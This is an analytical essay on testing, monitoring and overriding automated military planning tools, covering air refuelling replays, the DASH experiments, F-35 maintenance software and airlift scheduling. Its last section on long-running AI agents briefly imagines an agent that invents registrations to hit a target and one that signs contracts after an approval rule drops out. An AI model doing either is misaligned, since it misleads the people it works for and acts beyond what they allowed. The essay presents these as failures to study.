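In a replay, staff give the planner the requests and conditions from past days and compare its plans with the ones on record. Real records contain awkward requests and sudden closures that a simulation designer might not invent. But they show only what happened under the plans people carried out. If the near airfield never received more than 16 aircraft in a day, its records can't show what would happen with 20.

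The Pythagoras test was a replay of this kind, which replanned a year of air refuelling schedules. The natural baseline is the schedules that staff made at the time, and any gain over them is a prediction, because no tanker flew the new ones. The comparison can also overstate the gain. Late requests and breakdowns added to the tankers' actual fuel use, but a program that receives the whole day's requests at once doesn't have to adjust for them. A fairer replay would give the program each request only when staff had originally received it.

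Other figures for automated refuelling plans are predictions too. Roberto Guerrero, an Air Force energy official, told a conference that an automatic planning feature in Jigsaw should improve efficiency by another 10 to 15%. Federal News Network reports that Guerrero expected weekly fuel savings at one air operations centre to rise from about 200,000 gallons to about a million, and planning time to fall from 12 hours to four. The feature was still in development in 2020, according to Potomac Officers Club's *US Air Force Details Recent Milestones in Operational Efficiency*.

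Guerrero also gave the example of a 50-tanker schedule becoming a 48-tanker one, a cut of only 4%. The rest of the predicted gain would have to come from something else, such as shorter flights or more economical tankers. This is possible, since MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Aerial Refueling Optimization Engine* describes a program that saves fuel by planning the tankers together with the aircraft they refuel, instead of one after the other. In test scenarios, it used up to 12.6% less fuel than another planning method. That figure is not a comparison with human staff, and the program is not yet in operational use.

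A replay can also estimate how often plans will break a constraint, but even a perfect record is weaker evidence than most people expect. Suppose staff replay 365 days and find no violations. If the chance of a violation on any day is *p*, the chance of 365 clean days is (1 − *p*)³⁶⁵. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.8%, the 95% upper bound. At any higher rate, a clean year would happen less than one time in 20.

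At a rate of 0.8% a day, the chance of at least one violation over 90 days is 52%. The true risk may be far lower, even zero, but a clean year isn't enough evidence to rule out 52%. In general, after *n* clean days, the upper bound on the chance of a violation in the next *t* days is 1 − 0.05^(*t*/*n*).

| Days replayed without a violation | Upper bound per day | Upper bound over the next 90 days |
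|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 365 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 1,825 (5 years) | 0.16% | 14% |
| 5,257 (over 14 years) | 0.06% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the future will resemble the replayed year. A clean replay of a peaceful year is weak evidence about the first 90 days of a war. Few armed forces have 14 years of records from conditions that still apply, so replay alone cannot show that the risk is low.

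The calculation also assumes that the checker detects every violation. If it detects only half of them, a year with no detected violations is compatible with a true rate of 1.6% a day, which gives a 77% chance of a violation in 90 days. If the checker lacks the constraint, it will report no violations of it, however many occur.

### Review by the people who will carry out the plan

People who do the work can notice conditions that are in nobody's data. A truck driver, for example, might point out that the road to the airfield floods. But each reviewer sees only part of the plan, so several can approve their parts while the plan still fails.

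The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) give the best recent evidence of what reviewers find in machine-made plans. In each experiment, software teams had about two weeks to build a planning tool, and the Air Force then compared the tool's results with those of military staff.

The second experiment, in July 2025, involved choosing a weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude reported that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the software's plans would have worked. For example, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a plan might use a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can block the sensor's view. A reviewer could easily miss this omitted constraint because the plan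 otherwise looks normal. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones.

Henley's official account for the Air Force, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more favorable. Henley wrote that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" and that, in one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Only the 70% was an observed result; the higher figure was an estimate of what the corrected program would have achieved.

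The third experiment, in September 2025, produced much higher figures. Staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of those plans were viable and tactically valid. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software tool scored 97% and took less than a minute.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. The general's remark that some plans were not viable is compatible with accuracy "on par" with people, because people make unworkable plans too. The 70% and the 97% come from different tools doing different tasks. The third experiment required complete plans for varied problems, such as protecting a drifting ship or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. The 97% is also only the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published an average across the tools.

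Conditions in the third experiment also help explain the gap between software and staff. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that the scenario deliberately took staff outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). They had to read about 20 pages of new material and then work under time pressure with unfamiliar, unclassified data. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its program could use them. The result is therefore good evidence that software can apply a well-prepared briefing more reliably than people who have just read it, but weaker evidence about experienced staff doing their usual job or software working from untidy data.

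The 97% also doesn't measure whether the tools had learned to allow for weather. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan people can execute.

In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for three of those steps. The first identified possible threats or other objects, the second matched them with available forces, and the third produced plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports faster decisions, though the data analysis was unfinished. Chaining tools makes accuracy harder to judge, because an error in the first step can make a well-reasoned plan wrong. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three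 are right only 73% of the time. Henley's later account of the series, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes scenarios with logistics and changing rules of engagement, but neither article gives figures for the plans' viability.

There can also be too many plans for a person to review. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 30 seconds per solution, one person would need two and a half hours to review the solutions to one problem. Reviewers would do better with a handful of plans that differ in important ways, each with a list of the conditions it depends on.

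Army units have had mixed results using AI for planning. Colonel Ryan Bell, commander of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division, concluded after a year of using AI across his staff that language models were poor at developing courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). This is one commander's judgement of the tools his brigade had. An article from the Modern War Institute describes a more successful use, in which a brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write hard questions about a plan that people had made, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The officer then took the questions to the staff's coordination meeting. Using AI this way is less risky than having it write the plan, because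 a bad question wastes only a minute of the meeting, while a bad plan can go much further before anyone notices.

### A limited trial

In a trial, staff carry out part of the plan and compare the results with the prediction. Of the five checks, this is the only one that can help staff find a missing physical limit nobody suspected, but the trial has to be large enough to reach that limit.

Suppose the planner with no parking limit wants to send all 60 aircraft to the near airfield, and staff agree to try 30 first. The planner correctly predicts that 700 tons a day will arrive. Its predictions are wrong only above 48 aircraft, so a trial of 30 would not reveal the error. If staff then sent the whole fleet, they would receive 640 tons a day instead of 800.

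Staff should therefore expand a trial in steps small enough that a failure is tolerable, and compare the result with the prediction at each step. Going from 48 aircraft to 54 loses 60 tons a day until somebody notices the queue and sends the extra aircraft back to the far route. A trial also can't reveal a seasonal limit, such as winter fog, unless it lasts into that season.

### Watching a plan in progress

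Bad weather, breakdowns and new priorities can disrupt even a well-tested plan. At Air Mobility Command, flight managers looked after individual missions. They had too much data to watch and too many constraints to check, so they tended to solve each problem as it appeared, and a fix for one mission often harmed others. *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling* (Wilkins, Smith and colleagues, 2008) describes a prototype, the Flight Manager Assistant, designed to help with both the overload and the harm to other missions.

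The first part of the prototype monitored information about weather, airfields and aircraft, and picked out situations that needed action. The second part worked out how a change would affect all the missions and proposed a new schedule. Another module structured communication between the planning and operations offices so that they could agree on the change. Wilkins and colleagues built the monitoring on a framework already used to supervise robots and small military units, and the rescheduling on a tool that was moving into operational use. The abstract of their paper reports no measured results, so the prototype is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that this approach solves it.

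The two-airfield example shows how one local fix can force others. Under the best plan, 16 aircraft a day use every parking slot at the near airfield. Suppose one breaks down and misses its slot by six hours. Its manager gives it the next slot, which belongs to another aircraft. That aircraft's manager then takes a slot from a third, and because the airfield is full every day, the reassignments never end. Someone who could see every mission might instead send the late aircraft to the far airfield, which would add a day to its trip but let every other aircraft keep its slot.

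A monitor can miss the same problems as a planner. If it watches only the quantities in the plan, it will not report a queue of aircraft when the plan assumes no queue can form. It should also watch results that are hard to explain away, such as tons delivered, and raise an alarm when they fall short of the prediction, even if every listed constraint appears satisfied.

### Repairing the plan

When a disruption overfilled an airfield, Air Mobility Command's staff repaired the schedule by hand. They usually stopped at the first set of changes that worked, because the decision was urgent and there was too much data to search for a better one. Koepke and colleagues built a model to search for better repairs. It holds some aircraft on the ground longer so that no airfield's load exceeds the limit. Flying times stay the same, and no aircraft gets less time on the ground than its schedule requires.

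The model divides time into two-hour periods and looks for the repair with the smallest total penalty. For each period that an aircraft waits, the penalty is:

*a* × *D* + *b* ÷ *P* + *c* ÷ (*T* + 1) + *d* × *H*

*D* is 1 if the aircraft still has a flight that needs diplomatic clearance, and 0 otherwise. *H* works the same way for hazardous cargo. *P* is the priority of the mission, where 1 is the highest, and *T* is the number of periods until the aircraft is due to leave. Staff choose the weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

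The test used the schedule from March 2003, with 191 aircraft and 136 airfields. When each aircraft could be delayed by at most 16 hours, the model found no repair. With an 18-hour limit it found one, and raising the limit further improved the score by at most 0.2%. When a repair was possible, the model found the best one in 0.3 to 32 seconds, depending on the settings. The researchers examined 12 airfields closely. One solution delayed 32 aircraft and kept all 12 airfields within their limits.

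On these figures, a good repair takes hardly longer than a quick one. But the researchers had to assemble the data by hand, which was slow, so in practice the delay might come from entering data instead of searching for a repair. They also did not compare the model's repairs with those made by staff, so the size of the improvement over manual work is unknown.

A schedule that is better on paper can also be less stable, meaning that the repair disturbs more of what people are already doing. A crew may be asleep before a flight, and mechanics may be on their way back to work. The term *c* ÷ (*T* + 1) protects flights that are about to leave by making their delays add more points. With *c* at 100, delaying an aircraft due to leave immediately adds 100 points a period, while delaying one due to leave in 18 hours adds only 10. With *c* at 0.01, the timing makes almost no difference.

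In an example from Koepke and colleagues, an operator starts with *c* at 0.01, finds that a changed flight would interfere with a pilot's sleep, and chooses the solution with *c* at 100 instead. The model has no data on pilots' sleep, so the fix depends on the operator noticing the conflict.

In another of their comparisons, a lower total delay concealed longer delays to flights that needed diplomatic clearances. They raised the weight on mission priority from 0.01 to 100, and the schedules of seven aircraft changed. The total delay to those aircraft's first departures fell from 18 hours to 14, but the delay to the three that needed clearances rose from 2 hours to 12. Some countries want about two weeks' notice for a clearance and may refuse a late request. The model only adds a penalty for changing such a flight, but a refusal would make the flight impossible.

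Staff can weigh stability against delay by counting each changed flight as *k* extra hours of delay. Suppose one repair delays three aircraft by a total of 12 hours, and another delays ten aircraft by a total of ten hours. The totals are then 12 + 3*k* and 10 + 10*k*, so the second repair is better only if *k* is less than two-sevenths of an hour, or about 17 minutes. Few people who have had to wake a crew, warn an airfield and reload an aircraft would set *k* that low.

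A repair is also a new plan, and during an operation there is no time to replay it against past years or try it on a few aircraft. Staff can rerun the automatic checks, but these may be missing the same constraint as the planner. The only independent check left may be the people who receive the changed orders. They need to see exactly what changed and have enough time to object before the aircraft leaves.

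## When people overrule the planner

An override is a person's decision to change, reject or act against a planner's output. It may supply a constraint that nobody entered, as when someone rejects a schedule because it would interrupt a pilot's sleep, or it may make a good plan worse, as when someone rejects a schedule out of habit. The planner cannot distinguish these cases, so whoever runs it has to find out why the person rejected the schedule.

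Overrides came about differently in two American systems. F-35 squadrons overrode their maintenance software because its records were unreliable. The designers of the Barrel Allocator, an airlift scheduling tool, assumed that some missions would not fit within the limits, so they built it to help a person decide which limit to loosen.

### Sound aircraft, missing records

The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) handles maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and training for the F-35. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's main contractor, developed it. ALIS checks whether an aircraft may fly.

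Certain F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and of the hours left before they need replacing. F-35 policy allows an aircraft to fly only if ALIS has the record of every such part installed on it. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the aircraft should stay on the ground.

The rule is reasonable, since a part with no record might be long past its replacement date. But the check gives the same result for a worn-out part and a new one whose record got lost on the way. In planning terms, it applied a correct constraint to a wrong world model.

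For GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), auditors visited five of the ten US F-35 locations. Personnel at all five said that records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing, and that ALIS often grounded aircraft even though mechanics knew the parts were safe and correctly installed. At one location, the number of record problems ranged from none to 400 a week over six months in 2019, and squadron leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 bad records. Leaders at the other locations could also overrule ALIS, but how often they did so varied by location and part.

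GAO cites a Defense Department inspector general's finding that 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one location in June 2018, or 81%, arrived without the records.

Squadron personnel at all five locations dealt with this by tracking information such as inspection deadlines outside ALIS, because they did not always trust its data. One location estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, about three to six full-time jobs. Another had 20 people working full time to follow up on ALIS problems and press the contractor to solve them. Keeping separate spreadsheets also created a risk that mechanics would overlook something critical while copying data by hand.

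Flying against the signal was much quicker than correcting the record. To get a record fixed, a squadron sent the contractor a request, and an answer could take months. Squadrons could not search each other's requests, so several might report the same fault without knowing that someone had already solved it. The Defense Department also paid a fee for each request.

The auditors' evidence has limits. They chose the five locations to cover all three services and several kinds of base, rather than at random, and most of what they learned came from interviews. The people they interviewed also said that ALIS had become faster over the previous five years. But complaints this consistent across services are hard to attribute to a few badly run squadrons.

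### Hours on the ground

It is harder to say how much flying ALIS prevented. *F-35 Sustainment* (Maurer, 2020), testimony to Congress by the GAO director responsible for the audit, gives figures from the only two locations that had begun tracking this. At one, ALIS problems directly grounded aircraft for 16,221 hours in the year to September 2019, or 2% of the possible hours. At the other, the previous year's figure was 3,264 hours, or 0.5%.

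In the earlier audit, one location reported that its aircraft were on the ground for 9,262 hours, 9% of the possible total, while it waited for the contractor to resolve ALIS requests. That 9% is not directly comparable with the 2%, which leaves out time spent waiting for a resolution. The fleets probably differed in size as well. If "possible" hours means every hour of the year, 9,262 hours is 9% of the total for about 12 aircraft, and 16,221 hours is 2% for about 90.

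Officials at both locations that tracked direct groundings told the auditors that their counts were incomplete because they left out aircraft that flew against the signal. The more often a squadron ignored the signal, the fewer lost hours it recorded, so overrides made ALIS look better even though the records had not improved.

### What replaced ALIS

In early 2020 the Defense Department announced that the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN) would replace ALIS. ODIN has turned out to be an upgrade of ALIS under a new name. GAO's page tracking its recommendations describes the renaming in one place as done and in another as still to come, once the upgrade is complete.

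In 2014 the auditors asked for a way to measure how well the system performed. In November 2021 the department acknowledged that ALIS still could not collect measures of its effect on the fleet. The department documented a process for measuring performance in April 2026, with targets such as how quickly people can complete certain maintenance tasks, and the auditors then closed the matter.

That date is one reason why nobody can simply blame ALIS or ODIN for the F-35's readiness in 2025. A readiness rate is the share of time that aircraft can perform their missions. It falls by the same amount whether an aircraft is waiting for a pump, a mechanic or an electronic record. Maurer found that squadrons' ALIS groundings were recorded as supply or maintenance problems, which hid how much the software contributed. Without a separate count for 2025, it is unclear whether the software's effect on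 that year's figures was small or considerable.

Other causes were certainly large. GAO attributed the fleet's poor performance in 2019 mainly to shortages of spare parts, which even perfect records could not have supplied. The 2% and 0.5% figures from the two locations also suggest the direct effect there was modest, although both leave out the overrides and the extra work.

### Why a mostly wrong alarm still matters

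Personnel warned the auditors that squadrons accustomed to ignoring false alerts might ignore a real one.

Suppose a base has 100 aircraft, of which 5 are unfit to fly. The system flags all 5, along with 20 sound ones. Four flags out of five are false, so crews come to regard them as a nuisance and override 20 of the 25, picking them at random. Each overridden flag has a 5 in 25 chance of belonging to an unfit aircraft, so on average the crews fly:

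20 × 5 ÷ 25 = 4 unfit aircraft

| What the crews do | Sound aircraft flown | Unfit aircraft flown |
|---|---|---|
| Obey every flag | 75 | 0 |
| Override 20 flags at random | 91 | 4 |
| Inspect all 25 and override where the aircraft seems sound | 93 | 0.5 |
| Ignore the system | 95 | 5 |

The crews override 80% of the flags, which is exactly the share that is false, but they still lose nearly all the protection. They avoid flying an unfit aircraft only if the five they leave on the ground are the five unfit ones. If they choose at random, the chance of that is 1 in 53,130.

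The third row assumes that an inspection is right nine times out of ten. The crews then clear, on average, 18 of the 20 sound aircraft and 0.5 unfit ones. By inspecting aircraft before overriding the planner, they fly nearly as many as they would by overriding at random, with an eighth of the danger.

F-35 mechanics often knew a part was new because they had just fitted it, so they weren't choosing at random and were much closer to the third row. The risk grows when there are hundreds of problems a week and nobody has time to check them. It also grows in wartime. One commander told the auditors that the squadron would fly wartime missions with missing data and accept the risk.

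Better data helps less than it seems to if crews keep the same habits. Suppose a repair halves the false flags from 20 to 10, and crews still override 80% of all flags at random. They now override 12 of 15 flags, which on average still includes four of the five unfit aircraft (12 × 5 ÷ 15). The repair helps only if crews learn that flags are now more reliable, or use the time saved to inspect the aircraft that are still flagged.

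They won't learn quickly from experience. If an unfit aircraft has a 1% chance of failing on a given flight, a day with four such flights has a 96% chance of passing without a failure. After a month without failures, overriding looks safe. A better way to learn is to inspect a small random sample of the overridden aircraft. In the example, inspecting 5 of the 20 would find at least one unfit aircraft about 72% of the time.

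### Choosing which limit to loosen

Air Mobility Command calls the people who allocate its aircraft and crews to missions "barrel masters". There are usually more missions than aircraft, and requests keep arriving while earlier missions are in the air. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *AMC Barrelmaster Scheduling*, barrel masters routinely missed chances to use aircraft better because the problem was so large and time was short. The institute built the Barrel Allocator to help them.

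*Abstraction by Interchangeability in Resource Allocation* points out that users often reject fully automatic schedulers because nobody can completely formalise the constraints of a real workplace, but that people working alone are overwhelmed by the complexity of the task. Kramer and Smith (2002), developers of the Barrel Allocator, similarly argued in *Optimizing for Change* that even an optimal schedule is of little use if its users cannot understand it.

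In the method described in *Task Swapping for Schedule Improvement* (Kramer and Smith, 2004), each mission has an earliest pickup time, a latest delivery time, a priority and a list of air wings (the units that own the aircraft) that could fly it. Each wing has a fixed number of aircraft, and an aircraft is busy from when it leaves its home base for the pickup until it returns.

1. It takes the missions in order of priority and gives each one an aircraft from a suitable wing, if one is free in time.
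2. It marks any mission that does not fit as "unassignable". Every mission standing in the way has at least as high a priority.
3. It works out ways to fit the mission in by loosening a constraint, and compares their consequences.
4. The barrel master chooses one, or leaves the mission out.
5. It updates the schedule and disturbs the other missions as little as it can.

*Mixed-Initiative Resource Management* (Becker and Smith, 2000) describes the comparison of relaxations as a feature for when the aircraft cannot meet every requirement. The tool could also make room for a new high-priority mission, combine missions to reduce empty flying, and arrange tankers for flights that needed them.

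Here is an invented case. A load of medical supplies has to arrive by day 5, and both wings that could carry it are fully booked. The barrel master might see three options:

| Constraint to loosen | Medical supplies arrive | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Day 7 | The hospital waits two days |
| Number of aircraft the wing offers | Day 5 | The wing cancels a training flight |
| Priority order | Day 5 | A more urgent load of generators waits until day 9 |

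A program can calculate the dates, but it probably doesn't have the facts needed to make the right choice. The hospital may have a week's stock left, or the training flight may be the last chance for a pilot to stay qualified. The barrel master could check either with one phone call, and can see from the table whom to call.

A planner could instead find the smallest relaxation and apply it automatically. To do that, it would have to compare two days of a hospital's time with one pilot's training on a common scale, and any such scale depends on someone's guess. *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty* describes a later algorithm that lists several relaxations in order of preference, so a person can see the alternatives to the top-ranked one. The ranking still depends on preferences that someone entered beforehand, so it is best used as an order in which to consider the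 options.

### Searching harder before asking anyone

The Barrel Allocator's first pass can fail to place a mission that could have fit, because it is "greedy", meaning that it places each mission where it fits and does not go back. If an early mission takes the only aircraft that a later one could have used, the later one is left unassigned, even though rearranging the two would have accommodated both.

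Kramer and Smith's task-swapping procedure looks for such cases. It finds the periods when the suitable wings are fully booked and removes enough missions to fit the one left over. Then it tries to place the removed missions elsewhere, starting with the least flexible. If a removed mission has no free place, it repeats the process for that mission. If the search fails, it restores the old schedule.

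Which mission to take out matters a great deal. The best rule removed the one with the most room to move, measured by the following score, where a lower number means more flexibility:

total aircraft time the mission would need, added up over all suitable wings ÷ (length of its time window × number of suitable wings)

A mission that needs an aircraft for two days, has a ten-day window and could use any of three wings scores 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2. Another two-day mission with a four-day window and only one suitable wing scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The procedure removes the first mission because it is more likely to fit elsewhere.

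In tests on 100 problems, this rule placed an average of 42% of the missions that the first pass had left out. A rule based on how crowded each mission's time window was placed 38% and took almost three times as long. The researchers made the problems by randomly reducing the number of aircraft in one sample data set, so the percentage would probably be different in the command's daily work. A later refinement, which avoided removing missions unnecessarily, made the best rule more than six times faster and slightly improved its schedules.

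In those 42% of cases, a barrel master who went straight to the relaxations would have delayed a delivery or cancelled a training flight unnecessarily. This is a reason for caution about letting a planner request permission to break a limit. The other 58% may include more such missions, because the procedure does not try every arrangement. When a planner reports that no plan meets all the constraints, the user should know whether it has proved that none exists or only failed to find one.

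### How much barrel masters used it

The tool was slow to enter operational use. The institute planned for Air Mobility Command's control centre to start using it in August 1999, and Becker and Smith later expected operational use in early 2000. Smith, Becker and Kramer (2004), in *Continuous Management of Airlift and Tanker Resources*, report that the airlift version became an experimental module of CAMPS, the command's planning system, in September 2000, and that a tanker version was due in May 2003. They described the technology as "transitioning into operational use". In November 2005, Kramer and Smith's *The AMC Scheduling Problem* still described it in much the same way, as did Wilkins and colleagues in 2008.

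The eight-year transition suggests that the software was delivered but had difficulty becoming part of the daily routine. The institute now lists the project as no longer active. CAMPS, the system that contained the module, remained in use. The U.S. Air Force's 2020 budget documents call it the primary planning and scheduling tool for air mobility, but that is little evidence of how the module fared.

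Other sources suggest that people continued to do some of the work themselves. Second Line of Defense's *TACC Special Report* (2011), a collection of interviews from the control centre, has a chapter on the barrel subtitled "The Adjudication Piece". An article from Scott Air Force Base, where the command has its headquarters, says that planners used spreadsheets, email and conference calls to allocate aircraft several months ahead until they adopted the application Magellan in 2020. That is a different job from the barrel master's daily one, but it involves many of the same aircraft. USTRANSCOM's *Global Mission Scheduling*, an undated project summary, proposes another scheduling tool for the same control centre.

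There seems to be no public record of how many relaxations the tool offered, which ones barrel masters chose, or how those choices turned out. The institute reported that tests on historical data showed the potential to cut non-productive flying substantially, but this is a prediction about better schedules. The Barrel Allocator is a good model of how to organise an override, but there is little evidence of its results in service.

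### Do overrides improve the result?

Companies have far more data than armed forces do on what happens when people overrule planning software. Their software forecasts sales and orders stock every day, employees change some of its numbers, and the companies learn the outcome within weeks.

The largest well-known study of forecasts offers evidence both for and against human adjustments. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of them, people's adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests a bias towards optimism.

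A likely explanation is that people make large changes when they know something relevant, such as that a customer is about to run a promotion, and small ones when they merely feel they ought to contribute. The comparison is unusually direct because the software's forecast stays on file, so anyone can later score the original and adjusted forecasts against the same sales figures.

Overrides can help on average even when many of them do harm. Suppose staff override a planner 200 times. In 60 cases they know something important and save ten hours each time. In the other 140 they tinker and lose two hours each time. The net gain is 600 − 280 = 320 hours, so a manager could truthfully report that overrides help, but without the tinkering the gain would be 600 hours.

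The best evidence that overrides can correct for something missing from the model comes from store managers. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues studied 19,417 item-store combinations in five supermarkets. An automated system recommended when to order each item, and managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. They were correcting for the cost of handling goods in the store, which the system did not account for.

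The researchers inferred this from the pattern of orders, and a manager might also shift work to a quiet day for personal convenience. Either way, handling is a real cost to the company. The researchers then built a rule that imitated the managers' changes and applied it systematically. The managers had found the missing cost, but the rule accounted for it more consistently and spread the workload more evenly than they had, with about the same amount of stock.

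Field experiments can provide stronger evidence because researchers assign treatments at random. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a seller of car parts. Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. The data for an old product already cover most of what the merchant knows, but a growing product has a short and misleading sales history, so the merchant is more likely to know something that the data do not contain.

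Another experiment took place in warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where software told workers which box to use for each order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they had better information than the software and sometimes because the instruction was correct but too fiddly to carry out. The researchers trained a program to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Among the targeted packages, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and packing took 4.5% less time.

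A packing plan that only a very patient worker can carry out is missing a constraint, even if the items fit in the box. So is an airlift schedule that works only if every crew loads at record speed.

Overrides tend to help when the person has a specific fact that the software lacks, and to hurt when the person has only the same data and a hunch. The Army's item managers before the Iraq war were closer to the second group, since nobody had told them the size or length of the operation they were forecasting for. All of this research comes from commerce, where a mistake costs money and orders are frequent. Military staff get fewer chances to learn from the outcome, which ought to make their unexplained overrides less reliable.

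### Learning from rejected plans

If people's overrides reflect constraints missing from the planner, it could learn from them directly. The C-17 crew scheduler does this, according to an Engineers Ireland article. Such a program can learn preferences that no scheduler would think to write down.

But a rejection carries little information. If a scheduler rejects a two-week schedule with 40 assignments, the rejection doesn't show which assignment caused it. The program may need dozens of rejections to infer that two pilots clash, which the scheduler could have explained in one sentence.

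The program will also learn the schedulers' biases. If they keep saving the pleasant trips for their friends, a program that imitates them will do the same, and the favouritism will look neutral because it comes from a machine. When schedulers write down their reasons, someone can reject the bad ones. Few people would type "she is a friend of mine", whereas "these two pilots have fallen out" may be a good basis for a rule.

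Having to give a reason also seems to improve the decision itself. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, Goodwin (2000) found that people made fewer harmful changes to reliable forecasts when they had to explicitly request a change or explain it.

### Who may override, and what to write down

Who can override a limit should depend on the kind of limit. A scheduler can set aside a preference or a target. A safety limit should be overridden only by someone who has the technical knowledge to judge the risk and will be accountable for it, after an inspection wherever one is possible. When a limit protects something that matters to another group, such as a wing's training flights, that group should agree to the override. Nobody can override a physical limit, because the airfield will still have four parking spots even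 if a commander deletes the parking limit from the software.

The rules should also be the same everywhere. In the F-35 squadrons, maintenance commanders designated people who could release an aircraft with bad records, but the practice varied between locations, so the same fault might ground an aircraft at one base and not at another.

A useful log entry takes about a minute to write and records the planner's recommendation, what the person did instead, the reason, the evidence, who decided, and when the permission expires. An invented entry for the F-35 might read: "Grounded for a missing fuel pump record. Pump inspected, serial number matches the delivery note. Released by the maintenance officer for 48 hours. Record requested." Someone adds the outcome later. Flags that people obeyed belong in the log too, because otherwise nobody can compare them with the ones people overruled.

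A short list of reasons makes the entries easy to count, and each reason leads to a different repair.

| Reason | Example | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | The part is new but its record is missing | Correct the record and find out why it was missing |
| A constraint is missing | The airfield has no fuel truck at night | Write the constraint and test it |
| A limit is too strict | The parking limit is 13 but 16 aircraft fit | Ask the owner of the figure to check it |
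| The objective leaves out a cost | All the deliveries come on the busiest day | Add the cost of handling |
| This case is an exception | An earthquake changes the priorities | Let the permission expire and change nothing |
| The person prefers another plan | "We usually do it this way" | Compare results before allowing it again |

Somebody then has to read the log and act on it. A weekly count by reason is enough at first, and someone should look into any reason that appears three times in a month. Correcting up to 400 record problems a week one at a time is hopeless, but a count by cause might have shown early that most of the parts were arriving without records, which is a problem to solve with the supplier. The log should be open to every unit, so a squadron can check whether another has already solved the same problem.

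When schedulers keep overruling the planner for the same reason, staff should test a proposed constraint on old plans before adopting it. Suppose schedulers have rejected nine night arrivals at an airfield because there was no fuel truck after ten o'clock. A rule against all night arrivals would have blocked those nine, but also 30 that the schedulers accepted because the aircraft didn't need fuel. A rule against night arrivals that need fuel would have blocked only the nine. The rule also needs an owner and an expiry date, because the airfield may buy another truck.

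If the repair works, overrides for that reason should become rare. But the number of logged overrides could also fall because people have stopped filling in the log or started accepting whatever the planner proposes, as can also happen when people approve an AI agent's actions one after another. Staff can check by occasionally slipping an obviously bad plan into an exercise to see whether anyone rejects it.

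## How general-purpose AI agents lose constraints in long tasks

When a scheduler overrules an airlift planner, someone can check whether the constraint is in the planner's tables. An agent built on a language model has its constraints in the text it works from instead of in a table. That text changes during the task, so a limit the agent obeyed on Monday can be missing on Thursday even though nobody withdrew it.

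The agent that spends several weeks arranging a conference could break a constraint in four ways:

- Nobody stated it. One speaker uses a wheelchair, and the agent books a hall with stairs.
- Somebody stated it, but the agent dropped it when putting the plan together. The budget is $40,000, and the bookings add up to $46,000.
- It disappeared as the agent's working text grew or a summary replaced the text. The first message said to sign nothing without approval, and by the third week that sentence is gone.
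- It was in the text, and the agent broke it to reach the goal. The organiser wants 300 registrations, so the agent invents the last 40.

These failures need different remedies, because a more careful request would have spared the speaker the stairs but would not have stopped the agent from inventing registrations.

### Constraints dropped while the plan comes together

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 120 trips to plan, each lasting two to seven days, and 120 shopping lists to fill. Each travel plan needed a minute-by-minute schedule and an itemised budget. The agent looked up trains, hotels and opening hours in a database with about 7,700 records per task. The request stated some constraints, such as a flight after 7 a.m., but others appeared only in the database, such as an attraction being closed on the day of the visit. A program checked the finished plans.

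A modest failure rate on each kind of constraint is enough to make most long plans incorrect. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, produced a fully correct travel plan only 35% of the time, although it met all of the traveller's own requirements 83% of the time and passed an average of 88.5% of eight groups of common-sense checks. If failures were independent, 38% of plans would pass all eight groups (0.885⁸) and 31% would also meet the traveller's requirements, which is close to the actual 35%.

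The researchers also examined 80 failed travel plans by Claude Opus 4.5. They counted 101 failures to make the whole plan fit together, such as overlapping activities, and 86 violations of constraints that the traveller had not mentioned, such as booking four seats on a flight with two left. Many plans had several errors.

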